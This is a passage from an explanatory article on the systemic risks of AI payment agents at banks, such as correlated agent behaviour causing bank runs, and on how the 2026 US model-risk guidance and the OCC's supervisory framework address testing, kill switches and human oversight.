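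Customers' agents could have a similar effect on deposits. According to FedScoop, Senator Ruben Gallego warned at a hearing that agents empowered to look for risk could set off a bank run. If a million customers' agents read the same worrying article and each moved 5,000 dollars, the bank would quickly lose 5 billion dollars of deposits, even with a limit of 5,000 dollars per customer.

The matrix classifies these risks but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Davidovic and Tourpe stress that few institutions use payment agents so far, and they rely partly on evidence from automated trading. But the matrix helps explain why a bank might neglect the problem even if it could test for it, because others would bear much of the cost.

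A bank may not know how similar its agent is to other banks' agents. Greenberg Traurig points out that many software suppliers build their products on another company's AI model, so a bank can depend on a provider with which it has no contract. Two banks that buy from different suppliers might therefore be using the same model.

Central banks and payment system operators are better placed to test for this. They could simulate a day on which agents from several banks manage payments, and give all the agents the same bad news. Individual banks can reduce the risk by varying when they make non-urgent payments and by limiting how much an agent may hold back. Sending everything to people for approval isn't a reliable solution. Davidovic and Tourpe note that human review is insufficient when many failures happen together and time is short, and that the delay it causes can worsen the cash shortage.

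### What US guidance requires

The current US guidance on testing banks' models doesn't cover generative models or AI agents, and it isn't binding for the models it does cover. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued it on April 17, 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

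The guidance also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it would not normally cover a payment limit or a list of approved payees. Of the tiers in this design, the guidance clearly covers only a conventional fraud score. For such a score, it discusses testing during development, checking whether the method is conceptually sound, comparing results with actual outcomes, and validating products from outside suppliers. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

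The OCC addressed part of the gap on November 4 with the examiner material that Greenberg Traurig and Steptoe discuss. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new term for AI, announces the material as a supervisory framework. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework covers payments, and testing is one of its 16 components. According to Greenberg Traurig, it includes red-team tests, circuit breakers that stop an agent automatically, kill switches and tested fallback procedures. It also warns that human oversight can become less effective when people approve large numbers of cases. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant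 actions.

The framework bases the level of scrutiny on what a system can do rather than how advanced it is. In one of its examples, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach suits payments better than the definitions in the April guidance, which exclude both the agent and most of the rules that limit it.

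But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It guides examiners' questions, so a bank with a payment agent would still be wise to have test results ready. By contrast, the market-access rule that Knight broke requires brokers to have automatic controls that stop orders above preset limits, and their chief executives must certify those controls every year. Neither OCC document creates a similar duty for a bank that connects an agent to a payment system, although existing legal obligations still apply.
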